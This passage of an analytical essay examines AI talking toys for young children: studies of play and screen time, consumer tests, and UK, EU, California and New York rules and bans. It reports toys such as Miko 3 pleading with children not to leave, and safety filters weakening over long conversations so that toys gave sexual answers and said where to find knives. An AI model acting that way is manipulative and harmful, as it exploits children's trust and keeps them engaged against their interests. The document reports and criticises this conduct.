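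Gibson told Dezeen (*AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns*, 2026) that the toy's reply to "I love you" looked like a safety measure taken too far. She does not think a toy should say it loves the child back. She suggested it might instead say that the remark is sweet, explain that it is only a toy and doesn't have feelings like the child's, and invite a hug. She would want to try this with families first.

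Most of the parents and educators thought that AI toys could help children's communication skills, but nobody measured the children's language. The trials in which a smart speaker asked children questions about a story are much better evidence that machines can help with these skills.

Goodacre and Gibson recommend limits on how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them, clearer privacy policies, and labels that help families judge what they are buying. They also want manufacturers to test toys with children and consult safeguarding specialists before release. The Childhood Trust's *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide* adds that the companies behind the language models should give access only to developers who can demonstrate ethical design. The advice for parents is to play alongside the child and keep the toy in a shared room. This is sensible,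 but parents will find it harder to join a game with Gabbo than to supervise one.

### What fourteen short sessions can show

Gabbo refused one child's imaginary present, which shows that a toy on sale can spoil a child's game, but not how often this happens or whether it does any harm. Distracted adults also ignore imaginary presents, and no child in the study played with a distracted adult or an ordinary teddy for comparison. The children met Gabbo only once, when it was new, with researchers filming. *A super-duper awesome pet*, the paper on these sessions, therefore calls for research that follows children's play and relationships with the toys over time.

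The study is even weaker evidence about things that did not happen during it. Gabbo did not discourage any of the 14 children from leaving. But if it did this to one child in ten, there would still be about a 23% chance ($0.9^{14}$) of seeing no cases among 14 children. Most of the children may also have had no reason to leave within a quarter of an hour.

A study at the University of Washington went slightly further by bringing children back for a second session. Eight children aged 6 to 11 tried three Curio toys. They were curious at first, and delighted when a toy said its favourite number was seven. But the toys couldn't handle harder questions, and one child complained that a toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". The children ended up calling the toys ugly and evil and joking about throwing them into the sea. These were older children working with a group that designs technology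 with children, so they may have been unusually ready to find fault. Still, a toy that provokes this reaction will not displace much play or talk, because children will soon stop using it.

That is not very reassuring. R. J. Cross, who works on children's technology at the American consumer group PIRG, told WIRED that the failures are fixable, but that separate problems arise "when the tech gets too good". A successor to Gabbo that heard every word, accepted the present and asked about it the next morning would pass most of the Cambridge tests, but it would also be a stronger rival to a younger brother. The Guardian quotes a father whose son had talked to ChatGPT about trains for more than 10,000 words of transcript. The boy now thought ChatGPT was the coolest train lover in the world, and the father wrote that he could never compete. One anecdote is weak evidence, but this one involves a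 system without Gabbo's faults.

### Talk at home when a screen is on

Research on screens gives the best available idea of what a machine in the home might displace. Brushe and colleagues (2024), in *Screen Time and Parent-Child Talk*, recorded 220 Australian families every six months while the child was between 12 and 36 months old. According to HealthDay's *Toddlers Fixated on Screens Talk Less With Parents*, each child wore a T-shirt or vest with a recorder in it for the day. Software counted the words adults spoke near the child, the sounds the child made, and the conversational turns between them. The researchers worked out screen time from the electronic noise on the recordings.

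More screen time was associated with less talk, most strongly at 36 months. At that age, each extra minute of screen time was associated with 6.6 fewer adult words, 4.9 fewer child vocalisations and 1.1 fewer conversational turns. If the relationship is linear, an extra hour would be associated with roughly 400 fewer adult words and 66 fewer turns, though the figure for words could plausibly be anywhere from 90 to 700.

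These numbers do not show that screen time reduced talk. A mother whose employer moves her to an early shift might come home exhausted, put on a cartoon and say less than usual. The recorder would register more screen time and less talk, but switching off the cartoon would not make her less tired. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that another factor, here the new shift, affects both of the things being compared.

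Brushe and colleagues adjusted for the child's age and sex, the mother's education, the number of children at home, how many activities the family did together, and the main carer's psychological distress. This deals with the possibility that, say, less educated parents both use more screens and talk less. Repeated recordings can help further, because comparing a family with itself six months earlier removes the effect of anything about the family that stays the same. It would not remove the effect of the new shift, because a shift can change between recordings. So Brushe and colleagues go somewhat beyond what their method can establish when they conclude that screen time "is interfering" with talk.

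Because the recorder identified screens by their noise, it would also have missed silent use, such as a father scrolling on his phone. The Hospitalist lists incomplete coverage of screen exposure among the study's limitations.

Some displacement is still likely, given the experimental evidence. In *The Impact of Background Television on Parent–Child Interaction* (2009), Heather Kirkorian and colleagues watched 51 children aged one to three, each with a parent, for half an hour without television and half an hour with an adult programme on. Parents interacted with their children less, and less well, while the television was on. Each family was observed under both conditions, so differences between families cannot explain the result. The experiment does not show whether families make up the lost talk later in the day.

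Hours of use also leave out what children watch and whether anyone watches with them. Sheri Madigan and colleagues pooled 42 studies with nearly 19,000 children in *Associations Between Screen Use and Child Language Skills* (2020). More screen time was associated with weaker language skills, but the correlation of −0.14 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in those skills. Educational programmes were associated with stronger language skills (0.13), as was watching with a carer (0.16). Confounding affects these positive correlations too, since a parent with time to sit and watch probably also has time to read aloud.

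The pattern makes sense if much of a programme's effect comes from the talk around it. Brushe's institute, the Telethon Kids Institute (2024), suggests singing along with theme songs, repeating questions from the screen, and talking about a show afterwards. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre on the Australian findings thought that losing some contact with a carer might do less harm if the programme was educational and suited to the child's age. The expert also asked for studies that measure quality as well as quantity.

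Advice to parents has moved in the same direction. In *Media and Young Minds* (2016), the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended no more than an hour a day of high-quality programmes for children aged 2 to 5, with a parent watching too. Its more recent guidance puts less weight on a single time limit and gives families five things to consider, the 5 Cs: the child, the content, whether the child has other ways to calm down, what the media crowds out, and communication about it. The question about crowding out applies directly to a toy with no screen, for which an hourly screen limit is little help.

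### How a talking toy differs from a cartoon

A family can chat while watching a cartoon, but a child who is talking with a toy has less chance to talk with anyone else. Minute for minute, a conversational toy might therefore displace more talk with parents than television does, especially if it handles three-way conversation as badly as Gabbo. Unlike a cartoon, the toy also requires the child to speak. She could easily speak more each day in total while speaking less to her parents, and a researcher who counted only her words would report a benefit.

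The effect of an AI toy depends largely on what it replaces. Twenty minutes with the toy while a father cooks may replace very little conversation and give him some peace, but at bedtime it may take the place of a story and the talk that goes with it. The same product could therefore help in one household and harm in another, which is one reason to be suspicious of any single figure for the effect of AI toys.

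The possible benefits go beyond vocabulary. Common Sense Media, which is generally critical of the toys, accepts that when they work properly they can interest children in asking questions and exploring topics. Dana Suskind, a surgeon who studies early language, told Spichak that children who are anxious about reading find it easier to read to a robot, though they still have to learn to read in front of people. A child who has no siblings, or whose parents speak little of the school's language, might gain more than the average child in any of these studies, but nobody has tested this with an AI toy.

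Brookings' rule of thumb is that a good toy is 90% child and 10% toy. By that standard, a wooden block does very well and a toy that supplies the story, characters and jokes does badly. The rule shouldn't be applied too strictly, since a picture book also supplies a story, but it suggests that a parent could listen for how many of the ideas come from the child.

Parents can also use AI to get ideas for playing with their children. *Supporting parents' playfulness with their preschool children using generative AI* describes an app called In-Between. A parent types a few words about the situation, and the app suggests a way to start a story, a playful question and an idea for a game. The child plays with the parent and never talks to the AI. The developers had held only initial conversations with parents, so they don't yet know whether the app leads families to play more.

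Some newer products respond when a child walks away from them, which radios didn't do, so past worries about radio are an imperfect guide to these products. Sceptics can point out that new media have always alarmed parents. The Guardian mentions mothers in Arizona who complained a century ago that radio programmes were overstimulating and frightening, and most of those children presumably turned out fine.

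### Apps that make stopping difficult

*Prevalence and Characteristics of Manipulative Design in Mobile Applications Used by Children* (Radesky, Hiniker and colleagues, 2022) examined the apps used by 160 American children aged 3 to 5 who had their own phone or tablet. Data from the devices showed which apps each child spent the most time on, up to three per child, which gave 133 different apps. Two trained coders played each app for 10 to 15 minutes and checked it for 11 manipulative features. A feature counted as manipulative if it used interaction unsuited to the child's age, or reduced the child's autonomy, in order to make money.

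Only 26 of the apps had none of these features. The features that served to prolong play were the most common:

| Way of prolonging play | Apps (of 133) | Children with at least one such app (of 160) |
|---|---|---|
| A character presses the child to continue | 33 (25%) | 113 (71%) |
| False time pressure, such as a countdown | 23 (17%) | 102 (64%) |
| Navigation that makes it hard to stop or go back | 61 (46%) | 145 (91%) |
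| Lures, such as rewards shown as the child decides | 60 (45%) | 149 (93%) |
| Any of these | 86 (65%) | 152 (95%) |

The figures for children are higher partly because most children had two or three apps in the sample and partly because some of the offending apps were very popular.

The nearest equivalent to the bedtime plea is a game character pressuring the child to keep playing. In *My Talking Tom 2*, a cartoon cat asks "Do you want to give up?" when a player chooses not to go on to the next level. *Blockcraft 3D* sends a notification that "people are protesting your absence!" Other methods are less dramatic but probably just as effective. One game for small children has no close button, so the player has to exit through the settings, which few four-year-olds would think to do.

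Children's apps can be made without most manipulative features. Free apps had a median of three and paid apps had one, while apps from PBS's children's service had none apart from autoplay. Children whose parents had not graduated from college used apps with more of these features (a median score of 3.7, compared with 3.0 for other children). This difference complicates research on screen time, because a correlation between hours of use and poor development may partly reflect which apps the children use.

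Radesky and colleagues chose the apps on which children spent the most time, so the results may overstate how common manipulation is among children's apps in general. The study also cannot show that the features cause long use, because it did not compare these apps with ones that children soon abandoned. The coders were adults, and nobody watched a child trying to stop using an app, which Radesky and colleagues name as the next thing to study. They did establish that many companies had designed products to prolong use by children aged three to five, before any of those products could hold a conversation.

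### What happens when testers try to leave

Consumer groups have tested how AI toys respond when a user tries to leave. Cross found that Miko 3, a small robot for children aged 5 to 10, sometimes seemed upset. When a tester tried to switch it off, it might say, "Oh no, what if we did this other thing instead?" Curio's toy Grok responded similarly when PIRG's testers told it, "I want to leave". Miko's maker claims to have sold more than 700,000 units, WIRED reports. The robot's screen also shows children other activities, some of which cost extra. The company points out that parents can now turn off the robot's conversational AI altogether.

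A father in Singapore had a milder version of the same experience with a toy that cost S$40 (about US$30). Schoolbag's *I used an AI toy with my child* describes him trying it out on a vocabulary test. When he told it that he was tired and sleepy and didn't want to continue, the toy dropped the test, encouraged him, asked about his day and told him jokes.

Suggesting another game once is hardly sinister, and many babysitters would do it. The objection becomes stronger if the toy repeats the suggestion after a clear "no", or makes the child feel responsible for disappointing it. The published accounts report that Miko did this "sometimes", but not in what share of attempts or how many times it would ask before stopping. Both are easy to count, and a test that reported them would be more useful than another alarming quotation.

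Common Sense Media (2026) concluded that AI toys create emotional attachment through deliberate design features. The design may well be deliberate, since manufacturers advertise the toys as friends. But testing a toy shows only what the toy does, so it can't establish whether children who own one become attached to it. Nobody has yet measured how strong a child's affection for an AI toy becomes or how easily children give the toy up.

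Common Sense Media tested the AI toys Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 and found that 27% of their outputs were inappropriate for children, including risky advice and content about self-harm and drugs. Testers raise such subjects on purpose, so the figure does not show how often a child would hear inappropriate content in ordinary use. *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (Daily Voice, November 2026) reported on PIRG's latest round of tests, which covered seven toys. Two of them, a $120 panda and a rabbit, gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous objects, with the panda listing ten places to look for knives.

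The safety filters on those two toys became less reliable as conversations went on, so a toy that persuades a child to stay another half-hour also keeps the child talking when its filters work worst. Ulanoff (2026) reports in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* that Amazon started removing many such toys in early December and announced strict checks for future ones.

### A trial that could settle the question

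Researchers could randomly assign which families get an AI toy, then follow them for six months to find out whether the toys displace talk and play and whether children use them more than they want to. This trial would measure the effects of ordinary ownership, while the beetle trial proposed earlier would test whether a toy can give a child one particular interest.

The researchers could recruit parents who already planned to buy an AI toy for a child aged 3 to 5, so that the study wouldn't bring the toys into homes that would otherwise do without them. One group would get an ordinary soft toy and be promised a talking one at the end. The second would get a talking toy that says goodbye as soon as the child wants to stop. The third would get the same toy with its manufacturer's usual invitations to continue. An ethics committee might reject the third group, but a manufacturer could instead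 switch off the invitations for a random half of its existing customers, which would expose no child to anything new.

Comparing the first two groups would show what a polite toy adds or displaces, and comparing the second and third would show how much use is due to pressure from the toy. As a hypothetical example, if children talked to the polite toy for 25 minutes a day and to the insistent one for 40, the extra 15 minutes would be due to that pressure.

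The researchers would record a whole day at home before the trial, after three months and after six, as Brushe and colleagues did. People would have to check the recordings, because software might count a talking toy as an adult. At the end, the researchers would collect the toys and wait two weeks. As in the beetle trial, the wait would separate lasting changes from momentary ones. Each child would then spend half an hour in a room with blocks, dressing-up clothes, books and another child. Observers who did not know which toy the child had owned would note what the child chose, who started the games, and how the child reacted when it was time to stop.

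A trial like this would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups, which would be a modest effect, the number of children needed in each is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 392$$

Three groups would require 1,176 children, and if a fifth of the families dropped out, the researchers would need to start with 1,470. Recording every family beforehand would reduce these numbers. If a child's later score on a measure correlates at 0.6 with the earlier one, adjusting for the earlier score cuts the requirement to about 250 children a group. A study of this size is expensive for academic psychologists, but an industry that sells millions of toys could afford it.

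Random assignment would spread families like that of the tired mother on the early shift across all three groups, so their circumstances would not bias the comparison. Parents would still know which toy they had, and some might talk more to their children out of guilt. Six months is also too short to reveal effects that appear only at school.

The hardest practical problem is that the toys keep changing. PIRG's FoloToy bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o at first and on GPT-5.1 a few months later. By April 2026, according to WIRED, it was using a model that FoloToy would not identify, with one from the French company Mistral as an alternative. A manufacturer would have to freeze the software for the trial, and by the time the results came out, toys on sale would probably converse better than the one in the study. The comparison between the polite toy and the insistent one should stay useful for longer,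 because whether a toy lets a child stop playing depends more on what the manufacturer wants than on how good the language model is.

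## What design codes require, and the case for bans

The third point of dispute is whether lawmakers should protect young children by telling manufacturers how their toys must behave or by banning the toys' sale. The argument for a ban is that no rule about behavior will work on a product that talks to a child in private and changes with every software update.

People who think a system should satisfy a child's wants have the strongest reason to oppose a ban, because many children want a talking toy. The trustee standard depends on outside inspection, so people who accept it have a reason to do without the toy until there is an inspector.

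Most child-protection law deals with other dangers. The US children's privacy law, COPPA, requires companies to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from a child under 13. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 is mainly about illegal and harmful content. Since December 2025, Australia has required social media companies to keep under-16s from holding accounts. A toy could record a child only with a parent's consent, avoid illegal and harmful content, and comply with a minimum age, yet still beg the child to stay every night.

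### The UN Convention and General Comment 25

Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) requires a child's best interests to be "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children, so other considerations can outweigh them. The article names courts, legislatures, public authorities and welfare institutions, but applies to toy companies only through national law. The United States has never ratified the convention. The best-interests standard also can't determine which contested values a toy may encourage.

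The Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the convention, applied it to digital products in General Comment No. 25 (2021). It asked states to ensure that automated systems are "not used to affect or influence children's behaviour or emotions". This is the closest any official text comes to addressing preference shaping in general. Taken literally, this wording would forbid an automated reading tutor from encouraging a child who was about to give up. The Committee was discussing freedom of thought and presumably had manipulation in mind, but it offered no test for distinguishing manipulation from encouragement.

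According to the comment, digital devices should not replace the youngest children's contact with other children or with carers, and "precautions may be required", depending on what the technology is for and how people use it. General comments are non-binding guidance for states.

### Britain's design code

The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code (2020) sets 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use, one of which covers connected toys. The code, written by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes the child's best interests a primary consideration for companies.

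The standard on detrimental use forbids companies to use children's personal data in ways "shown to be detrimental to their wellbeing", or in ways that go against official advice or industry codes. The first part applies only once someone has shown the harm, and nobody has followed children with AI toys for long enough to do that. Under the ICO's more specific guidance on features that prolong use, companies should not use personal data to reward a child for continuing to play. They should give the child a neutral choice about whether to continue, without suggesting that the child will miss out.

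The standard on nudging forbids only techniques that lead children to "provide unnecessary personal data or turn off privacy protections". The ICO's 2019 draft also covered nudges that extend a child's use of the service, but the final wording does not. A toy that says "please don't go" to every child therefore probably doesn't break the code, though one that uses its record of a girl's love of dinosaurs to keep her talking may well break it.

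### European Union law

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age "with the objective, or the effect, of materially distorting" their behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The words "or the effect" matter because a system trained on engagement can learn to plead without anyone at the company intending it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban give the example of a toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture.

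It is less clear whether the ban covers the bedtime plea. Half an hour of lost sleep is not obviously a significant harm, though under the Act's preamble harms can build up over time. A regulator would also have to show that the toy had distorted the child's behaviour. For a four-year-old with few settled habits, that raises the same problem as choosing an inaction baseline.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms open to minors must give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission recommended that platforms switch off by default features that encourage excessive use, such as autoplay and rewards for visiting every day. It also recommended that platforms rely more on what minors say they want, and less on tracking what they do, when choosing what to show them. This second recommendation is unusual among official texts because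 it addresses how a system infers preferences, but it will help a fourteen-year-old much more than a four-year-old.

The guidelines are not binding, and they apply to platforms where users share material with the public. They would often cover a video recommender but not most talking toys. From 2030, a new EU toy safety regulation will require manufacturers to consider risks to children's mental health.

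### Guidance from UNICEF and 5Rights

The third version of UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and Children*, published in December 2025, sets out ten requirements for governments and companies. One is to support children's best interests, development and well-being. This goes beyond preventing harm, but UNICEF leaves it to others to decide when influence on a child supports development.

5Rights, a British charity whose founder Beeban Kidron led the campaign in Parliament for the UK code, published its *Children & AI Design Code* in 2025. The code sets out a procedure for developers to find and reduce risks to children at every stage of a system's life, from conception to retirement. A toy company that followed it would have to ask, before any child owned its bear, whether the bear would keep children from going to bed. This procedure may do more good than another statement of principle, but the code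 is voluntary and doesn't limit how much a system may influence children.

### New York's list of forbidden features

New York has gone much further in regulating what chatbots may say to children. On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that requires companies to block harmful chatbot features for users under 18 (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

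The features Yanes describes match items on a longer list in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 9051-B* (2026). A chatbot may not suggest that it is alive or feels human emotions, imply that it has a personal relationship with the user, flatter the user, make emotional appeals, or encourage secrecy. It also may not use personal matters the user revealed more than twelve hours earlier. The bill applies to any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive replies in ordinary language, so it would cover a talking toy.

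"Please don't go" is plainly an emotional appeal. The limit on memory would also stop a toy from using what a child confided one night to start a conversation the next. This instrument addresses the bedtime plea more directly than the others do, and it requires no proof that the child's wants have changed.

The list also covers harmless behaviour. It includes claims to be a fictional character who is alive, so a language-model version of Elinor, the cartoon character who taught children science, could hardly introduce herself. The same clause could stop a toy from playing a dragon in a child's game, and a ban on personal opinions would stop it from naming a favourite colour.

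Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes the Business Council of New York State as saying the bill "would effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. The bill restricts features rather than access, but a company may find it cheaper to exclude minors than to build them a separate version.

### The bans in California and New York

Four weeks later, Hochul signed a second law, which keeps a class of toys off the market. California had already passed a similar temporary ban. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reproduces the final California text, and the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 9408-A* (2026) contains the New York text.

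| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 10 September 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
| Starts | 1 January 2027 | 22 February 2027 |
| Ends | 1 January 2031 | Five years after it starts |
| Toys covered | Physical products for play by children under 16 | Toys for children aged 12 and under |
| What makes a toy illegal | A chatbot able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | An AI companion designed to simulate a lasting relationship |
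| What the law forbids | Making, selling or exchanging the toys, or stocking them for sale | The same, and distributing them |
| Enforcement | The civil liability that already applies to companion chatbots | Penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation |
| Study of the toys' effects | None required | None required |

CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) shows that an earlier draft of the California bill covered toys for anyone under 18. New York's law comes too late for Christmas, and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… toy story* notes that it does not prohibit owning or using the toys.

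The New York ban may be narrower than its publicity suggests. According to TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026), the governor's office described it as covering toys that "use the internet to hold conversations with kids". But the text applies only to toys containing an "AI companion", as defined in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025). *Section 1700* defines this as a system designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering users and their preferences to keep them engaged, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

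The definition joins these conditions with "and", so a manufacturer that removed the toy's memory could argue that the ban did not apply. Pleading is not among the conditions, so a toy without memory that begged a child every night to stay might fall outside the ban, although the October law would still forbid the begging.

California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, which makes it harder to avoid. It also exempts a stand-alone smart speaker that neither sustains a relationship nor is likely to provoke an emotional response in the user. Both states have therefore banned artificial companions for children but still allow other conversational machines.

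New York's attorney general does not have to prove that a toy injured anyone. But the penalty clause mentions only "operators" (those who operate or provide the AI in a toy), so it is unclear whether a shop that only sold the toy could be fined. The version its sponsor first introduced, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 9408* (2026), would have allowed penalties against any person who broke the law.

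Some retailers have withdrawn toys without waiting for a ban. Amazon, Target, Walmart and Macy's removed a talking plush cat after NBC News shared its test results with major retailers, TechSpot reports, and Amazon says it will take steps to restrict sales of AI toys where they are banned. A Maryland bill to regulate the toys failed and a federal bill has been introduced, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*.

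Britain has no such ban, but 52 MPs and peers have asked for one in a letter led by Baroness Finlay of Llandaff. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that campaigners delivered the letter to Downing Street on 20 November. It asks the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, to use his existing powers to stop sales to children until the toys are proved safe. Two weeks earlier, *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) had reported that at least 28 AI chatbot toys were on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing.

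### The case for withholding the toys

One argument for keeping AI toys from young children is that nobody knows whether the toys do lasting damage, because the experiments so far have been too short to tell. Children Now (2026), the advocacy group that sponsored California's bill, argues for a pause so that lawmakers can modernise safety rules, and wants to ensure that "children are not used as experimental subjects".

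The comparison with experiments is fair. If a university wanted to give one of these toys to four-year-olds for a year, an ethics committee would weigh the risks, researchers would explain the study to parents and get their permission, and they would follow the children. A company can sell the same toy to a million families without doing any of this. The children cannot consent, and although their parents can consent for them, as they do for swimming lessons and operations, that consent means little when the toy's effects are unknown.

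Waiting also seems to do little harm. Delaying a vaccine by four years would lead to deaths, but a child without a talking bear still has ordinary bears, picture books and perhaps somebody to read them. Most of what the toys might teach can also be learned later. But if the toys turn out to make children give in to a machine from ages three to six, those children may find it harder to catch up on practice at deciding for themselves.

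Supporters add that removing bad toys individually does not work. Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026) reports that a plush bunny that gave a tester sexual answers was back on sale from a different retailer after 48 hours. That was one reason more than 150 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys until they were shown to be safe, rather than have them "withdrawn one at a time after harm is found". Withdrawing the toys later would also be harder on children, because some would already be attached to them.

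A simple calculation shows how much this argument needs. Suppose that having a toy for a year does a child 1 unit of good if the toy is harmless and $L$ units of harm if it is harmful, and that the chance of its being harmful is $p$. Suppose also that researchers will discover the truth equally soon whether or not the toys are on sale. Selling them in the meantime is then better only if

$$(1-p) > pL, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad L < \frac{1-p}{p}$$

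If there is a one-in-ten chance that the toy is harmful, waiting is better when the harm would be more than nine times the benefit. If the chance is one in four, the threshold drops to three times. Someone who thinks the benefit is a few months' amusement and the possible harm is lasting difficulty ending relationships can easily judge the harm to be that much larger, and so favor waiting, while believing that the toys are probably fine.

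The calculation has two weaknesses. It treats $L$ as an average, though the harm might fall heavily on a few children and miss the rest. More seriously, it assumes that researchers will learn the truth equally soon with or without a ban. If a ban also stops the research, nobody will be closer to an answer in 2031, and the same argument will justify waiting again.

Caution can also go too far. Under ParetoUD, an objective that lets a system act only if no version of the user would object, a teacher could not introduce a book. A legislature that demanded proof of safety for every new influence on children would make the same mistake, since nobody has proved picture books safe. An AI toy differs from a book because it adjusts what it says to the particular child, out of the parents' hearing, on behalf of a company that may profit from longer use. These differences justify stricter requirements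 for the toy than for a book, but not a demand for proof that it is safe.

### What children would lose

The obvious drawback of a ban is lost learning. Smart speakers and cartoon characters that respond to young children have helped them learn. If an AI toy could do the same every evening in homes where nobody has time to read aloud, children in those homes would miss a lot by waiting four or five years for one.

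But those benefits came from a speaker and a television programme, and neither ban is aimed at such products. A speaker that reads a story, asks questions about it and keeps no memory of the child is not a companion under either definition. The objection that bans would deprive children of learning is therefore weak against the laws that California and New York passed. It would be much stronger against a rule that kept young children from all conversational machines, or if companionship itself made children learn more, which nobody has tested.

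Accessibility is a better objection to a ban. A child who cannot hold a book or speak clearly may get more from a patient machine than other children do, and an anxious child may use it to practice saying things that are too frightening to say to a person. Neither text has an exception for toys designed for disabled children or recommended by a therapist. But the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), a statement from the sponsor of New York's ban, describes the risks as especially acute for children who are isolated or have autism, depression or anxiety. Neither side has trials of AI toys to support its claim. An exception for supervised use by a speech therapist would let some of these children benefit and also produce evidence.

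Opponents also fear that children will use adult chatbots instead. The bans apply to physical toys, so a four-year-old can still talk to a chatbot on a parent's phone, as the boy who loved trains did with ChatGPT. A general chatbot may be less suited to small children than a product designed for them, and many companies' terms exclude young users. New York's October law is meant to address this by requiring companies to check users' ages, but if a father passes the check and then hands his phone to his child, the child gets the adult version.

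We don't know how many children would switch to a phone. The phone's owner will want it back, and the child won't have it in bed all night. A toy ban could therefore reduce the total time young children spend with companions, even if some children switched to something worse.

### Standards instead of bans

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* makes the main argument from principle against the ban. Existing toy law names particular hazards, sets limits and holds manufacturers to them. Under the moratorium, a manufacturer gains nothing by making a safer toy, because even a perfectly safe one would be illegal. The foundation also feared that the bill would cover tutoring tools and learning platforms. It was writing about a draft that covered children under 18. The final law covers only physical products for play, so this fear now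 applies mainly to talking robots that teach.

The point about incentives is a good one, because a company that spent heavily on making a bear that never pleaded would be no better off in California in 2028 than one that spent nothing. The first company could still benefit in other states and countries, but only if parents could tell its bear from the other company's, and at present they can't.

Standards need something to measure. To test for choking hazards, American regulators use a small cylinder about the size of a young child's throat, and a toy for under-threes fails if any part of it fits inside. No comparable device exists for attachment, but regulators could measure some of the toy behavior that may cause it. A laboratory could tell a toy "I want to stop" in thousands of ways and count how often its replies discouraged stopping.

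If a toy lets the child leave without pleading in all of $n$ independent trials, the laboratory can be 95% confident that its true rate of pleading is below about $3/n$. Showing that it pleads less than once in a thousand goodnights therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, which software could run in an afternoon. If 100,000 children said goodnight to such toys each evening, they could still hear up to 100 pleas a night. The certificate would also lapse whenever the manufacturer changed the language model, and one toy bear has used at least three models in about a year.

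Standards can probably control a toy's pleas at bedtime. They are much less able to control an influence that nobody has thought to measure, such as a child finding the toy better company than a younger brother. The dispute between design rules and bans is partly about which kind of influence matters more. Good standards would make a ban unnecessary if the main danger is that toys pressure children. But if the main danger is that toys take the place of other people, a polite toy might be the most harmful kind, and rules about how it speaks to children would not help.

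Design standards and bans also overlap more than the two sides suggest. A choking standard bans toys that fail a test, and New York's ban allows toys that lack certain features. The toy industry is also involved in lawmaking. The Toy Association's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* describes the trade group's work with an industry coalition on two other California bills, which would set rules for companion chatbots in all kinds of products.

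For children under about six, I think the case for a pause on companion toys is stronger than the case against, mainly because the proven benefits come from machines the pause doesn't cover. The case for a pause is much weaker for ten-year-olds, because they can say more about what a toy is doing to them and will meet chatbots elsewhere anyway. Cluley (2026), in *New York bans AI chatbot toys*, reports that Common Sense Media draws a similar line, advising families to avoid AI toys for children aged five and under and to be cautious with them for older children.

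### What should end or extend a moratorium

New York's bill originally required four state bodies to report within four years on fifteen matters, including whether the toys teach anything, whether children become dependent on them, whether they replace human contact, and whether parents use the controls. The amended bill dropped the study. The sponsor's statement in June still described a task force at work during the ban, but the text that passed doesn't create one, and neither does California's law.

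The bans may hinder research. New York forbids "distributing" a chatbot toy in the state and makes no exception for universities, so a trial that gave toys to families there would arguably be illegal. Researchers could still work in other states or in Britain, or study toys that families already own. A legislature that bans a product because too little is known about it should at least permit approved studies, and preferably fund them.

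A moratorium should end for a type of toy when its makers can show that it lets children leave and that owning it does not take much away from a child's talk and play with other people. Laboratory testing can establish the first. The second requires a trial like the one already described, comparing a polite talking toy with an ordinary soft one.

A trial that merely "finds no difference" should not be enough. With $n$ children in each of two groups, the margin of error on the difference between them, in standard deviations, is about

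$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With 50 children in each group, the margin of error is 0.39 standard deviations. Even if a study of that size found no difference, the result would be compatible with a loss of 0.39, about twice the modest effect that the larger trial was designed to detect. With 392 in each group, the margin is 0.14. Lawmakers should decide beforehand how large a loss they would accept, and lift the ban only if every value within the margin of error is better than that limit. Otherwise a manufacturer could get the ban lifted by paying for a study too small to detect a loss.

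Legislators would have reason to extend the ban if a toy's effects persisted after researchers took it away, or if it seriously harmed a small group of children whom parents could not identify in advance. If the results supported ending the ban for eight-year-olds, it should end for them even if the effects on three-year-olds were still unclear. Trials might show that the toys improve children's vocabulary but reduce their play with friends. Legislators would then have to judge whether the gain is worth the loss, because a trial cannot settle that.

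It now seems most likely that a ban will reach its last year before anyone has done the research, which is also the hardest case to decide. If manufacturers had refused to share their records or to keep a toy's software fixed long enough to test it, an extension would be fair, because they would otherwise benefit from ignorance they had caused. If the state had never paid for a study, the case for an extension would be weak. Under the current laws, the bans expire whatever the reason the research is missing. California's lapses on 1 January 2031 and New York's in February 2032 unless lawmakers act, and critics will then again have to show that the toys do harm.

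## Behavioural norms for systems that talk with young children

Bans and safety standards don't specify what a toy should say to a child who won't go to sleep. Most countries allow companion toys, and even the bans in California and New York allow speakers that read stories. Somebody still has to write rules for how these systems talk, and those rules have to stay the same as the child's wants change.

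### A role instead of a set of preferences

One way to get steady rules is to base them on the AI's social role rather than the user's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system with a narrow job should meet the standards of that job, and that a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. For example, a maths tutor who drops fractions because the pupil has come to hate them is a worse tutor, even if the pupil is pleased.

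They think much current training already works this way. Paid raters mostly judge how well the model does its job, by assessing whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, although companies say they train models on people's preferences. A toy company could ask its raters whether a good nursery teacher would have given the same answer, rather than whether the child enjoyed it.

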